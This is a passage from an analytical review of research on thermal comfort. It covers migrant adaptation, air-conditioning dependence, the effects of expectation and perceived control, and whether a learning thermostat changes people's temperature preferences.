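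The main limitation is that the first-year movers and the four-year movers were different people. Northerners who hated the cold may have gone home, leaving the more tolerant ones to answer the survey. Suppose that nobody's feelings changed, that 30.4% of arrivals were comfortable and that all of those stayed. Roughly 70% of the uncomfortable arrivals would then have had to leave to raise the comfortable share to 58.9%. That seems unlikely, so selective leaving is probably only part of the explanation. Movers may also have bought heaters or found better flats over time. Luo and colleagues excluded southern residents who had floor heating or radiators, to keep the regions distinct, but this may have removed the movers who were least willing to adapt.

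Studies that follow the same people avoid some of these problems. In *Thermal adaptation of southern migrants to the district heating environment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tracked 74 first-year students, some local and some from the south, through six weeks of winter in China's severe cold region. The two groups' neutral temperatures differed by up to 1.1 °C at first and by 0.7 °C after the southerners had acclimatized. Yang and colleagues estimate that the southerners got used to the heated rooms in about a week but did not fully adapt to the humidity until the sixth week. This agrees with the fast adjustment to warmth in the larger survey. The gap between the groups narrowed by 0.4 °C, which gives a rough idea of the size of the adjustment over a few weeks.

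The longest follow-up, *Thermal comfort environment for migrants* (2021), used a climate chamber, a laboratory room with controlled conditions, to repeatedly test people who had moved to a cold region of China. They came from three other climates: severe cold, hot summers with cold winters, and hot summers with warm winters. How warm or cold people said they felt depended on where they had come from and how long ago they had moved. Those from the severe cold region gradually became less sensitive to temperature, and those from the region with hot summers and cold winters became more sensitive. After two years the three groups had almost the same comfort range, with lower limits between 23.5 and 23.8 °C and upper limits between 27.6 and 27.8 °C.

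This is stronger evidence than the survey, because the researchers chose the test temperatures and tested people at several stages. But the participants had not moved at random, and they lived in ordinary surroundings between tests. *Perceptive and physiological adaptation of migrants with different thermal experiences* (Dong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports repeated chamber tests of migrants from the same three climates. The migrants needed a larger difference between their old and new surroundings to adapt to cold than to adapt to heat, which is a further sign that the two kinds of adaptation are unequal.

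If the asymmetry also applies to small changes, the office staff would adapt slowly to a room 1.5 °C cooler. If they had stopped complaining after one winter, it would more likely be because they had put on cardigans or given up than because their preference had changed. They would adapt faster to a controller that warmed the room whenever someone asked. They might soon come to expect the extra warmth, and object when the controller tried to return to the old setpoint. But the Chinese evidence comes from people whose winter homes had changed by 6 to 12 °C, so it may be a poor guide to a change of 1.5 °C.

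### Is air conditioning addictive?

Researchers have asked whether air conditioning in hot countries raises expectations, as heating seems to. Luo and colleagues cite the American researcher Willett Kempton, who in the 1990s described a dependence on air conditioning so strong that people often called it an "addiction". They also cite a comparison by Nicol and Humphreys, which found that comfortable temperatures in heated or cooled offices varied much less in the 1990s than in the 1970s.

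*Thermal history and comfort in a Brazilian subtropical climate* (De Vecchi, Cândido and Lamberts, 2016) tested the idea in two university classrooms in Florianópolis, on Brazil's southern coast. The researchers collected 2,292 questionnaires from 544 students during ordinary classes, while instruments recorded the conditions. The windows stayed closed and the ceiling fans stayed on, but students could switch the air conditioning on or off. About half (53%) said they spent time in air conditioning every day.

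The two groups described the room in nearly the same way but differed over whether it was acceptable. In each group, about 86% of sensation votes were between "slightly cool" and "slightly warm". Yet when the standard effective temperature reached 26 °C, 65% of votes from students with daily exposure were "unacceptable", compared with fewer than 30% from the others. When De Vecchi and colleagues asked which form of cooling they would choose, 54% of the exposed group and 24% of the other group chose air conditioning. That share rose with exposure, from 42% among those with less than four hours a day to more than 60% among those with more than eight.

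This pattern could arise because exposure creates a taste for air conditioning, or because people who cope badly with heat install it at home and use it for longer. People have less choice about exposure at work, so examining it separately could help distinguish the two explanations. The questionnaire asked where students had been exposed, but De Vecchi and colleagues grouped preferences only by total hours. Men were also much more likely than women to prefer air conditioning, which would distort the comparison if a larger share of the more exposed students were men.

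Laboratory tests show that people used to different indoor conditions can also differ in how warm or cold they feel. *Climate chamber investigation of the effect of indoor thermal histories* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared people used to air-conditioned rooms with people used to natural ventilation. In cold winter conditions, the air-conditioned group felt much colder, even at the same standard effective temperature and the same skin temperature. Testing in a chamber rules out differences in the room on the day, but it cannot show why one group had spent more time in air conditioning.

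"Addiction" is too strong a word for this evidence. It implies that the need persists or gets worse when the supply stops, and De Vecchi and colleagues leave open whether the effect is reversible. The northerners who moved south come closest to a test of withdrawal, though from heating rather than cooling. Their demand factor fell, which suggests that raised expectations can come down again, but over years rather than weeks.

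### When people set the temperature themselves

Some of the strongest evidence against adaptation comes from experiments in which a person sits in a climate chamber and has the temperature adjusted until it is exactly as they like it. In the 1970s, Fanger used this method to test winter swimmers, workers from a refrigerated storeroom, people who had lived for a long time in the tropics, and control groups. According to de Dear and Brager's review, all of them chose approximately the same temperature. De Dear and others later repeated the tropical experiment in Singapore with heat-acclimatized students and got similar results. After a five-day humid heat wave in Connecticut, the people Gonzalez tested preferred a higher temperature during exercise than they had before, but their preference at rest did not change significantly.

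Experiments at fixed temperatures support the same conclusion. *Thermal Comfort Study of Young Chinese People in Hong Kong* (Chung and Tong, 1990) reports an experiment in which 134 students in standard clothing sat for three hours in a chamber at a constant temperature between 21 and 28 °C. Their neutral temperature was 24.9 °C. Earlier experiments had given 25.7 °C for Danish students and 25.6 °C for Americans, and the differences were not significant. If the corrected slope from naturally ventilated buildings (0.18) applied in a chamber, a group used to outdoor temperatures 15 °C warmer than another's should have a neutral temperature 2.7 °C higher. The Hong Kong students' neutral temperature was slightly lower than the Danes'. Chung and Tong ran their sessions between November and April, when Hong Kong is cooler, so the expected difference may have been smaller than 2.7 °C, but a large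 effect should still have been visible.

These results rule out the simplest version of the adaptive view, in which a person's favourite temperature depends on the climate they are used to and stays the same in any room. They are easier to reconcile with the narrower claim that living with a temperature may change people's tolerance more than their ideal. People who can choose any temperature show which one they like best, while people in a survey often report what they are willing to accept. In the Chinese survey, both groups of movers rated the heated northern homes as more comfortable, and in Brazil the two groups differed over acceptability while reporting much the same sensations. A chamber is also an unfamiliar place, so people may have no expectation of how warm it should be, and standard clothing removes one of the main ways in which they adapt.

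A field study in England also found no adaptation among people who controlled the temperature of their own rooms. *Exploring the link between thermal experience and adaptation to a new climate* (Amin and Teli, 2018) describes four surveys of 48 residents of single-occupancy accommodation in Southampton between October 2015 and April 2016. Some were long-term UK residents, and others had recently arrived from colder or warmer climates. Over the six months, the newcomers' preferred temperatures showed no sign of moving towards those of the long-term residents.

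However, people who can heat a room to the temperature they are used to may never spend long at the local one. The Southampton result is therefore consistent both with fixed preferences and with preferences that depend on indoor exposure, which people were able to keep constant. Amin and Teli suggest that indoor history plays a role, because newcomers from cold climates kept their rooms relatively warm, and 94% of them had had heating in their previous homes. An automatic controller sets the temperature unless people override it, so its users may be more likely to adapt than the residents of Southampton were.

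### Do rooms change people, or do people choose rooms?

The same ambiguity affects the large databases. Suppose that every group of office workers has a fixed comfort temperature, somewhere between 20 °C and 26 °C. Each group opens windows, adjusts thermostats or complains to the manager until the room is within half a degree of what it likes. A survey would find that neutral temperature and indoor temperature matched almost perfectly, although nobody had adapted. Now suppose that every group originally liked 23 °C, had no control over the room and gradually came to like whatever temperature it was given. The survey would find the same match between neutral and indoor temperature.

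In a real building, both processes probably operate at once. Managers respond to complaints, and people who dislike a room may leave. Wealth and local customs can also affect both a building's temperature and what its occupants are used to. Neither a higher correlation nor more records of the same kind would help separate these explanations.

Occupants don't choose the weather, so the modest outdoor slopes of 0.28 and 0.18 are better evidence that exposure affects comfort than the near-perfect indoor correlation. They are still imperfect, because people in hot and cold climates differ in many ways besides their exposure to heat. The Huai River policy is more useful, since the government decided which cities would have heating. But Luo and colleagues compared cities that were far apart, such as Harbin and Shanghai, whose outdoor climates also differ. Comparing similar towns just north and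 just south of the river would keep the weather nearly the same.

An experiment could go further by assigning temperatures at random. In the example office, half of the staff could work at 22 °C for a winter and half at 20.5 °C. Before and after, each person would spend a few hours in a separate test room, in standard clothing, where they would set the temperature they liked best and say whether several fixed temperatures were acceptable. Comparing each person with their own earlier results would remove lasting differences between individuals, and random assignment would prevent people who liked cool rooms from choosing them. The researchers would need to record temperatures at home, where people also spend much of their time, and to test anyone who left before the end.

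If the group at 20.5 °C later chose a cooler test room than the group at 22 °C, living with the lower temperature would have changed what they liked best. If both groups chose the same temperature but the cooler group accepted a wider range, it would have changed only what they tolerated. If the groups did not differ on either measure, a better explanation for the lack of complaints would be that people wore warmer clothes or did not report their discomfort. Swapping the groups' temperatures for a second winter would show whether any change reversed and whether people adapted to warmth faster than to cold.

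None of the studies above combined random assignment to a temperature with repeated tests of the same people. If individual changes in preferred temperature had a standard deviation of 1 °C, an experiment that did both would need about 64 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 °C. With only twenty people, ten in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 1.3 °C or more. Assigning whole floors instead of individuals would require more people, because colleagues on the same floor share their surroundings and influence one another. Large office owners have enough staff for such an experiment, and they could have an opportunity to run it if they adopt Parkinson and colleagues' proposal to shift setpoints slowly enough for occupants to adapt.

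## How expectation and perceived control change the verdict on the same room

De Dear and Brager inferred the role of expectation only by ruling out other explanations. Laboratory researchers can test expectation directly by keeping the room the same and changing only what people believe about it. Some have varied what people expect the temperature to do. Others have varied perceived control, which is how much people believe they can change the conditions, whether or not they can. These beliefs can change as soon as someone reads a notice, while the effects of living with a temperature take weeks or years to develop.

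### What people expect the temperature to do

*The effect of thermal expectation on occupants’ response to moderate temperature ramp* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest and best-controlled of these experiments. Thirty people, half of them women, each took part in two one-hour sessions in a climate chamber, where the temperature rose steadily from 25 °C to 29 °C. The researchers told them before one session that the temperature would stay stable and before the other that it would gradually rise, in random order. When participants expected a stable temperature, they felt significantly cooler, were more satisfied, reported more pleasure and had less desire to cool down. Their average skin temperature and heart rate did not differ between the sessions.

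Fanger's model would predict identical votes in the two sessions, because none of its six inputs changed. Participants who felt equally warm were about equally satisfied whatever they expected, so expectation seems to have changed their satisfaction by changing how warm they felt. In the Brazilian classrooms, by contrast, the two groups differed over acceptability but hardly over sensation. Beliefs can influence a sensation vote, which seems purely descriptive, as much as they influence a judgement.

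Each person attended both sessions in random order, so lasting differences between people and practice cannot easily explain the result. With 30 people, the experiment had about an 80% chance of detecting an average change half as large as the standard deviation of individual changes. The main doubt is that participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers expected (a demand effect), because telling them the room would warm up also suggested which answer would make sense. Skin temperature did not change, but this cannot settle whether people felt warmer or only said so. They may also have wanted cooling because they expected the room to get hotter, even if they did not yet feel warmer.

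If the result also holds for slow cooling, the controller in the example office would get better votes by lowering the temperature without announcing it. The size of the difference is unknown, because Shao and colleagues raised the temperature by 4 °C in an hour, while the office cooled by 1.5 °C over a year.

Shao and colleagues describe their experiment as the first causal evidence linking expectation to thermal comfort. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the influence of environmental information on perceived indoor environmental quality*, had already given people false temperature readings, though in a weaker design. They divided 48 students in Chongqing into three equal groups. Each group spent an hour at each temperature and then answered a questionnaire. Nine days later, each group returned to the same temperatures but was shown different information, both on a large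 screen and next to the questions. The ratings were a green "Good" for 25 °C, a yellow "Fair" for 27 °C and a red "Poor" for 29 °C.

| Group | First visit | Second visit | Change in votes at 27 °C | Change in votes at 29 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No information | True temperature | None | None |
| 2 | No information | True rating | Cooler, more satisfied | None |
| 3 | True temperature and rating | Temperature and rating one level too favourable | Cooler, more satisfied | None |

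(The table counts only statistically significant changes.)

When the third group read "25 °C, Good" in a room at 27 °C, its votes did not differ significantly from its earlier votes at a true 25 °C. But when the students read "27 °C, Fair" in a room at 29 °C, they found the room significantly warmer and less satisfying than they had at a true 27 °C.

The order of the temperatures may explain much of this. On the first visit, the third group reached 27 °C after an hour at 25 °C. On the second visit the researchers left out 25 °C, so the students came to 27 °C almost straight from outdoors, where the average temperature before the sessions was 33 °C. A room at 27 °C probably feels cooler after a hot street than after an hour of air conditioning. The false reading made no difference at 29 °C, which the students reached from 27 °C on both visits. Temperature order can't explain the second group's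 result, because its sequence was the same both times, and the first group's unchanged votes suggest that a repeat visit alone had little effect. But because the rating was printed beside the question, it is hard to tell whether the students felt differently or were just being polite.

Showing people the true temperature alone did not significantly change their thermal votes in this experiment. Tang and colleagues cite a 1980 experiment by Rohles and Kerulis in which people who knew the temperature felt warmer than people who did not. A rating probably has more influence than the temperature alone because it also indicates how to judge the room.

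### Information about a fan

The same information can affect people differently depending on what they already expect. In *Exploring Information and Comfort Expectations Related to the Use of a Personal Ceiling Fan* (Rissetto and Schweiker, 2024), 76 people spent half a day in a test office at 30 °C, each with a ceiling fan they could adjust. A week earlier, they had answered questions about what they expected of indoor temperatures and fans. On the day, half watched a short video about sustainability and climate policy, and the other half watched a longer version that also explained how ceiling fans work and their benefits. The researchers hoped the longer version would activate personal norms, people's own sense of what they ought to do, and that those who cared about saving energy would then find the warm room more comfortable.

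Participants with positive expectations of both the temperature and the fan were more comfortable than those with positive expectations of the fan but negative expectations of the temperature. This difference appeared only among people who had seen the longer video. Rissetto and Schweiker conclude that such messages can make people with positive expectations more comfortable.

Their published coefficients suggest a less encouraging interpretation. On a five-point comfort scale, the longer video was associated with a rise of about 0.2 points among people with positive expectations of both, and a fall of about 0.9 points among those with negative expectations of the temperature. So the gap widened mainly because the second group was less comfortable. Perhaps praise for a fan irritates people who already doubt they will be comfortable at 30 °C.

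Both interpretations are tentative. Rissetto and Schweiker chose a sample large enough to detect a big difference between two groups, but this result depends on comparing six subgroups of 9 to 16 people. The expectation groups differed in comfort but not in sensation, preference, acceptability or perceived air quality, and the researchers tested the video's effect only on comfort. Demand effects are also likely, since a video that presents a fan as good for the climate makes it awkward to complain about the heat. That awkwardness would not explain a fall in comfort, though.

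### Believing in the controls

Some of the best-known evidence on perceived control comes from research on noise. Hedge, in *Effects of Personalized Environmental Control (PEC) on User Comfort, Health and Typing*, recounts experiments that Glass and Singer published in 1972. Participants falsely believed they could stop a loud, annoying noise, but the researchers asked them to try not to, and most complied. The noise had weaker stressful after-effects on these people than on others.

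Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental study of the influence of anticipated control on human thermal sensation*, found a similar effect for heat. They kept the conditions in a climate chamber the same and varied whether people expected to be able to control them. In neutral to warm conditions, expecting control lowered the sensation vote by 0.4 to 0.5 points and improved the comfort vote by 0.3 to 0.4 points. At the rate sensation votes changed with temperature in de Dear and Brager's centrally conditioned buildings, cooling the room by about 1 °C would lower the sensation vote by the same amount.

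Part of this effect could be self-justification. A person who could have cooled the room and didn't may conclude that they are comfortable enough. Zhou and colleagues also tested a version in which participants would have to pay for the cooling, and found no significant difference. A price gives people another reason to leave the cooling off, so the effect should have shrunk if self-justification were the whole explanation. Demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want, are harder to rule out, because people who are told they now have control can easily guess the expected result.

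Another experiment suggests that believing they have control can also make some people less comfortable. Researchers had 24 people sit for two hours in a room at 18 °C. After the participants had settled in for half an hour, the researchers told them that nobody could adjust the temperature. Before the last half hour, the researchers told them that they could now adjust it, although it stayed the same. People who strongly expected a neutral temperature felt better once they believed they had control, but people with low expectations became less tolerant of the room and ended up uncomfortable. They may have accepted 18 °C when they thought it was fixed, and minded it more once they thought they could change it.

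The phase in which participants believed they had control always came last, after an hour and a half at 18 °C, so some of their discomfort may have come from getting colder. Anyone who tried to raise the temperature would also have noticed that nothing happened. The 24 participants were divided by their expectations, so each group was small.

*The ambivalence of personal control over indoor climate* (Hellwig, Schweiker and Boerstra, 2020) describes an experiment in Karlsruhe in the summer of 2013 that tested how people react to a control that does not work. Participants had either no control over a ceiling fan, control over a working one, or control over one that turned the wrong way and so barely cooled them. They rated the working fan best, and the ineffective fan about the same as having no control, or slightly worse. In a 2014 press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology,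 Schweiker said, "There clearly is no placebo effect." The original report, *Presenting LOBSTER, an innovative climate chamber* (2014), attributes people's greater acceptance of warmth to the effectiveness of the control rather than to control itself.

That conclusion is too broad, given Zhou and colleagues' results. People in Karlsruhe could feel within minutes that the reversed fan did little, so they may not have believed in it for long. The experiment shows that a switch adds little once people find out it doesn't work. The working fan also cooled people, so the experiment can't isolate any effect of believing in it.

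### The same air, with and without the controls

Researchers can separate the effect of perceived control from the effect of cooling by letting people use a working control, then giving them the same conditions without it. Boerstra, te Kulve and colleagues (2015), in *Comfort and performance impact of personal control over thermal environment in summer*, did this with 23 people and desk fans in a room at 28 °C. In the first session, which lasted about two and a half hours, participants adjusted their own fans whenever they liked, and the researchers recorded the settings. In the second session, the researchers operated the fans from the next room and replayed each person's own settings, so each person had the same temperature and pattern of air movement in both sessions.

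Participants rated their control significantly higher in the first session, but they were no more comfortable and had no fewer headaches or other symptoms that people associate with poor indoor air. They performed better in the second session, when they had no control. According to a summary of Boerstra's doctoral thesis published by REHVA, the European federation of heating and ventilation associations, they rated their own performance 4.2 percentage points higher in that session, and did 10.4 points better at addition and 8.2 points better at multiplication. Boerstra suggests this is because operating a fan takes up some of people's limited working memory.

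The claim that people work better without control is weak, because practice is a simpler explanation. The researchers had to record the session with control before they could replay it, so everyone did the arithmetic without control on their second visit. An earlier conference paper on the same experiment, *Effect of personal control over thermal environment* (2013), also reported that control had no direct effect on performance.

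The comfort result deserves more weight, but the fixed order affects it too. If people felt more at ease on their second visit, that could have hidden any discomfort from losing control. With 23 people, the experiment could also easily have missed an average change smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations of the individual changes. Demand effects, on the other hand, would probably have favoured control, because anyone who noticed that the knob had gone could guess that the researchers expected more discomfort without it.

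Hedge's own experiment avoids the fixed order. Twelve people typed in paired cubicles that started at 26.7 °C. One person in each pair could set the temperature on a computer, and the experimenter gave the other person the same temperature without saying so. After lunch they swapped roles. On a 100-point scale, people rated their comfort at 59.5 with control and 56.6 without it, which was not a significant difference. They typed about the same amount in both roles. They rated overall air movement significantly higher with control, but with more than 25 ratings to compare, chance alone would be expected to produce about one such result.

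Hedge concludes that benefits of personal control found elsewhere came from better physical conditions. Twelve participants are too few to support so firm a conclusion, because an experiment of that size reliably detects only changes at least about 0.9 times as large as the spread between individuals. The matching was also imperfect, and in one pair the average temperatures differed by 1.2 °C. Still, people who had to live with a stranger's choice of temperature were nearly as comfortable as people who chose for themselves. Most participants chose about 25 °C (Hedge had expected 21 to 22 °C), so the strangers' choices were perhaps rarely far from their own.

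Hedge also suggests that an automatic system could learn people's preferences and provide the right conditions without anyone operating a control, which is what the office controller is designed to do. However, in both experiments somebody had chosen the settings by hand, either the same person in an earlier session or a neighbour at that moment. A controller has to predict those choices and may get them wrong.

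### Control in offices and classrooms

People in real buildings tend to be more comfortable when they feel in control. In *Operable windows, personal control and occupant comfort* (2004), Brager, Paliaga and de Dear studied a naturally ventilated office where some people had more control over the windows than others. Instruments at each desk measured the conditions continuously, and workers answered a web survey several times a day, giving over 1,000 responses in each of two seasons. People with different degrees of control responded differently even when their conditions, clothing and activity were the same. According to Hellwig and colleagues, people with high perceived control were comfortable in summer at a temperature 1.5 °C higher than those with low perceived control.

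This is one of the largest effects in the literature, and careful measurement makes it unlikely that the people with more control just had cooler desks. But nobody assigned the desks at random. Someone who controls a window usually sits near it, has daylight and a view, and may be more senior. The same people also answered repeatedly, so 1,000 responses carry much less information than one answer each from 1,000 people.

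The difference was smaller in Italian classrooms. Torriani, Lamberti and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the impact of perceived control on thermal comfort and indoor air*, collected 859 questionnaires in 26 heated rooms, from primary schools to a university. The neutral temperature was 21.7 °C for students who felt they had control and 22.2 °C for those who did not. The effect weakened as the rooms got warmer, which makes sense in winter if control matters most to people who are cold. They also cite a chamber experiment by Luo and others in which perceived control helped more as conditions became more severe.

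In both field studies, comfort may have influenced perceived control. A cold student is more likely than a comfortable one to notice that the radiator is out of reach. Boerstra's work suggests how much this might matter. Among 1,612 people in 21 Dutch office buildings, and again among 236 people in nine others, those who reported more control were also more comfortable. When he gave people identical air with and without control in the laboratory, he found no difference in comfort.

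The nine buildings also show that perceived control depends partly on the equipment. Most of the workers had both an adjustable thermostat and a window they could open, yet they rated their control over temperature at only about 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. When the researchers turned the thermostats up, rooms warmed by 2.5 °C per hour in some buildings but only 0.2 °C per hour in others. At the slower rate, a room takes five hours to warm by one degree. The workers' impressions of how fast their heating responded closely matched the measurements.

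Other people in the room also reduce perceived control. Hellwig and colleagues describe an experiment by Schweiker and Wagner that varied only the number of people in a test office and kept the available controls the same. With more people present, participants used the controls less and were comfortable only at lower temperatures. Hellwig and colleagues attribute this to the need to negotiate, although a fuller room is also noisier and has less space per person. A wall thermostat shared by twenty people may therefore give each of them very little sense of control.

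### When control makes a difference

There is good evidence that beliefs can change votes without a measurable change in the body, but it comes mainly from Shao and colleagues' experiment, in which the beliefs were about the temperature itself. Results on perceived control conflict. Zhou and colleagues found a clear benefit, while neither Boerstra and colleagues nor Hedge found any. In the room at 18 °C, the direction of the effect depended on what people had expected.

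Differences in experimental design may explain part of the conflict. In Zhou and colleagues' chamber the conditions stayed the same, so people without control had no prospect of relief from the warmth. In Boerstra and colleagues' second session, the fans still delivered the air that each person had chosen earlier. If control makes people more comfortable mainly because they know discomfort need not last, it should matter a lot in Zhou's experiment and little in Boerstra's. This would also fit the Karlsruhe result, since people can't expect relief from a fan that doesn't cool, and the finding that control matters more in severe conditions. Nobody has tested the explanation directly, for example with an experiment that varies both whether people have control and whether they already get the conditions they would choose.

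In the example office, staff who trust the controller to keep them comfortable would then lose little comfort if they never touched the thermostat, while staff who expect it to get things wrong would lose more. Staff in two offices could therefore give different votes at the same setpoint if they have had different experiences with their heating.

### Wanting control without feeling better for it

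About two thirds of the participants in Boerstra and colleagues' experiment said they preferred the session in which they controlled the fan, although they had been no more comfortable in it. With 23 people, a majority that large could arise by chance even if people in general were evenly split. But office surveys also support this preference for control. Hellwig and colleagues report that in numerous field studies the vast majority of occupants wanted control over their indoor climate, and in Boerstra's nine buildings only about one in three workers was satisfied with the amount they had.

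Giving people more control does not always make them much more comfortable. In the pilot study *The impact of personal environmental control on the performance*, more control over a thermostat improved comfort only marginally, and the building used energy less efficiently when people had full control. Hellwig and colleagues compare control over a building to Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment, in which shoppers enjoyed having a large selection but bought less from it and were less satisfied with what they chose than shoppers offered a smaller one.

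People could have several reasons for wanting control that makes them no more comfortable. They may want it in case their needs change. A fan that replays yesterday's settings is fine until the person comes in from a run or has a fever, and a session of two and a half hours rarely includes such an event. They may also value deciding for themselves, whatever the effect on comfort. Or they may be wrong about how comfortable they would be without control. Only the last explanation would make the preference a mistake that experience could correct.

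A further experiment could help tell these reasons apart. After trying both sessions in random order, participants could choose between a fan they control and an automatic one for the following month, and say how much money would make them switch. Most of those who wanted control as insurance should be satisfied with a button that overrides the automatic fan in an emergency. People who value deciding for themselves would still want the ordinary control. Those who had misjudged their own comfort should ask for less money after a month with the automatic fan.

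Comfort votes alone would not reveal any of these reasons. Suppose the office manager removed the wall thermostat and the controller kept providing the temperatures the staff would have chosen. Going by Boerstra and colleagues' results, the average comfort vote might hardly change, even if two thirds of the staff wanted the thermostat back. The questionnaire would have to ask about the thermostat separately, because staff cannot express a wish to control the temperature themselves by asking to be warmer or cooler.

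## What has changed when the votes change

Ruth works in an office that a learning controller keeps at 21 °C. In her first week she asks for more heat. A year later, at the same air temperature, humidity and air speed, she asks for no change, and the controller's data now indicate that 21 °C suits her. She may have come to like it, but she may also be wearing a thicker jumper, or be just as cold and tired of asking.

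### A stricter definition

Deciding whether Ruth's preference is endogenous, meaning that it depends on the controller, requires separating it from everything else that affects her vote. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) defines preferences as attributes of a person that, together with beliefs and capacities, account for what the person does in a given situation. In Bowles's example, someone takes aspirin because they dislike pain and believe the pill will relieve it. Someone who lost that belief would stop taking aspirin but would dislike pain as much as before.

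Bowles adds that a preference has to explain behaviour outside the setting that produced it. If Ruth accepts 21 °C at work but still heats her flat to 23 °C as she always did, the office has probably changed how she behaves there but not what she likes.

Her preference between two temperatures is therefore endogenous to the controller if three things are true:

- She would rank the temperatures differently if the controller had kept the room at another temperature all year.
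- The difference remains when her clothing, bodily condition, beliefs about the room and way of answering are the same in both cases.
- The difference also appears elsewhere, such as at home or in an unfamiliar test room.

The first condition compares two possible years, not two dates. Ruth might have changed anyway, perhaps because she moved to a colder flat. And if she would otherwise have come to want a warmer room, the controller could have influenced her even though her answers never changed.

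This is narrower than Bowles's own usage, which also counts habits, addictions and the way a person interprets a situation as preferences.

### Six explanations for one vote

Each explanation for Ruth's new answer predicts a different result in some test.

| What changed | Example | Test | Result if this is the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing or behaviour | Ruth wears a thicker jumper and gets up more often | Repeat the vote with the clothes and activity of her first week | She asks for heat again |
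| Her body | In the same cold, she produces more heat or loses less | Repeat a fixed cold exposure from her first week and measure skin temperature and heat production | The measurements differ, and her vote reverts if they do |
| A belief | She used to expect the room to get colder in the afternoon | Change only what she hears about the room | Her vote changes with the information |
| Use of the scale | She now answers "warmer" only when she is really uncomfortable | Let her set the temperature with an unmarked dial, then promise to act on her votes | She chooses the same warmth as in her first week, but still votes for no change at 21 °C |
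| Resignation | She is still cold but thinks asking is useless | Promise to act on her next vote | She asks for heat |
| Her preference | She likes a cooler room than she used to | Use the dial in an unfamiliar room, with the other factors held constant | She chooses a lower temperature than in her first week, and lower than similar colleagues who spent the year in a warmer office |

Several explanations can be true at once. Ruth might own a thicker jumper and also have given up asking. Changing her clothes or promising to act would then each reveal only part of the explanation.

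Asking her why she changed her answer would be easier, but people don't explain such changes reliably. *Accounting for Changing Tastes* (Jacobs, 2016), a survey of economic theories of preference change, notes that someone who learns unconsciously from experience may be unable to tell whether they have new information or a new preference. People who like to think of themselves as consistent may also attribute a new answer to their circumstances when their preferences have changed.

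Jacobs also notes that a test of whether preferences are stable has to assume that people choose consistently. If Ruth sets the dial to 21 °C on Monday and 22.5 °C on Tuesday, a single reading from each year cannot show whether her preference has changed. She would need to set the dial on several days in each year.

The tests could also affect what they measure. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that asking people for their preferences helps form those preferences, and that people often come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if their original preference was weak. So setting a dial in the first week might give Ruth a favourite temperature she did not have before. Researchers could check for this by testing some of her colleagues only at the end of the year.

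Most of the tests need first-week measurements, which an ordinary controller doesn't have. The promise to act on a vote doesn't need them, so it is a sensible place to start.

### A simple model of habit

The simplest model of a preference that follows exposure has one number for each person, the habit level *h*, which is the temperature the person is used to and likes best. If the room is at temperature *T*, then in each period:

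new *h* = *h* + *a*(*T* − *h*)

discomfort = (*T* − *h*)²

The fraction *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the person adapts. At 0 the habit level never moves, and at 1 it matches the room after one period.

Suppose Ruth starts with a habit level of 23 °C, the room stays at 21 °C and *a* is 0.1 per month. Her discomfort is 4 at first. After one month her habit level is 22.8 °C and her discomfort is 3.24. After twelve months her habit level is about 21.6 °C and her discomfort is about 0.32. If she asks for heat whenever the room is more than 1 °C below her habit level, she stops asking after seven months.

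The model is too simple in several ways. It implies that Ruth would eventually be perfectly comfortable at 5 °C. It also assumes that people adapt to warmth and cold at the same speed, but those who moved between heated and unheated homes in China adapted at different speeds. Finally, it predicts that Ruth would set a dial to 21.6 °C, but people used to the cold showed no such shift in preferred temperature in Fanger's chamber.

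A different formula fits the chamber results better. Suppose Ruth's favourite temperature stays at 23 °C and she simply minds the difference less:

discomfort = *k*(*T* − 23)²

If *k* falls from 1 to 0.08 over the year, her discomfort at 21 °C falls from 4 to 0.32, as before. Votes at 21 °C would be the same under both formulas, but under this one she would still set the dial to 23 °C.

### Tastes that never change

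In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argue that economists should explain cases like this by changes in prices or incomes, broadly understood, rather than changes in taste. They propose treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people.

Their method is to separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household combines purchased goods with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", and only these commodities appear in its utility function, the formula that ranks outcomes. In their main example, a person wants music appreciation, *M*, and produces it from listening time, *t*, and a stock of musical skill, *S*:

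*M* = *M*(*t*, *S*)

Past listening increases *S*, so each further hour produces more appreciation, and the person therefore consumes more of it. In the model, the value of a unit of appreciation never changes, although an observer would say the person had acquired a taste for music.

Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction. In harmful addiction, past consumption reduces the stock. Someone who uses heroin for euphoria later gets less euphoria from the same dose. If their demand for euphoria is not very sensitive to its cost, they use more heroin even as their euphoria falls. "Harmful" refers only to the shrinking stock. Stigler and Becker even say that preventing the use would leave a user who accurately foresaw the consequences worse off.

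For Ruth, the commodity would be thermal comfort, and the stock would be her skill at staying comfortable in a cool room. Over the year she has learned which jumper to bring, where the draughts are and when to get up for tea. The same 21 °C now gives her more comfort, though she values comfort just as much as she did before.

Stigler and Becker accept that their view cannot be proved directly, but they defend it as more useful. A change in taste can explain any behaviour after the fact, they argue, while changes in prices and incomes have to be consistent with the rest of economic theory. Jacobs replies that stable tastes can explain anything too, and that whether preferences are stable is strictly "a matter of definition". Whenever behaviour changes, an economist can find some factor that changed at the same time and add it to the utility function, or assume an unobservable one. Jacobs's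 main example of an unobservable factor is Stigler and Becker's stock of skill.

### When the choice of description matters

Votes cannot show whether Ruth's preferences have changed, because the habit equation can be read in two ways that predict the same vote after every possible sequence of temperatures. If her preferences are about temperatures, they changed when her favourite fell from 23 °C to 21.6 °C. If they are about closeness to the temperature she is used to, *h*, they have stayed the same, since the room has altered *h* but not the formula (*T* − *h*)². Bodily acclimatization is ambiguous in the same way, since Ruth might want to feel exactly as warm as before and now feel that warm at 21 °C.

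The descriptions make different predictions once we specify whether the stock is skill or habit. An experienced colleague could teach a newcomer much of a skill in an afternoon, while a habit would form only with time in the room. Stigler and Becker also argue that people invest less in new skills when they have less time to benefit from them, and use this to explain why older people change less when their surroundings change permanently. An employee on a two-month contract would then have less reason to learn to cope with 21 °C than a permanent employee, whereas under the habit equation both adapt at the same rate. Votes combined with contract lengths could therefore distinguish these two specific theories, but could not show whether tastes in general are fixed.

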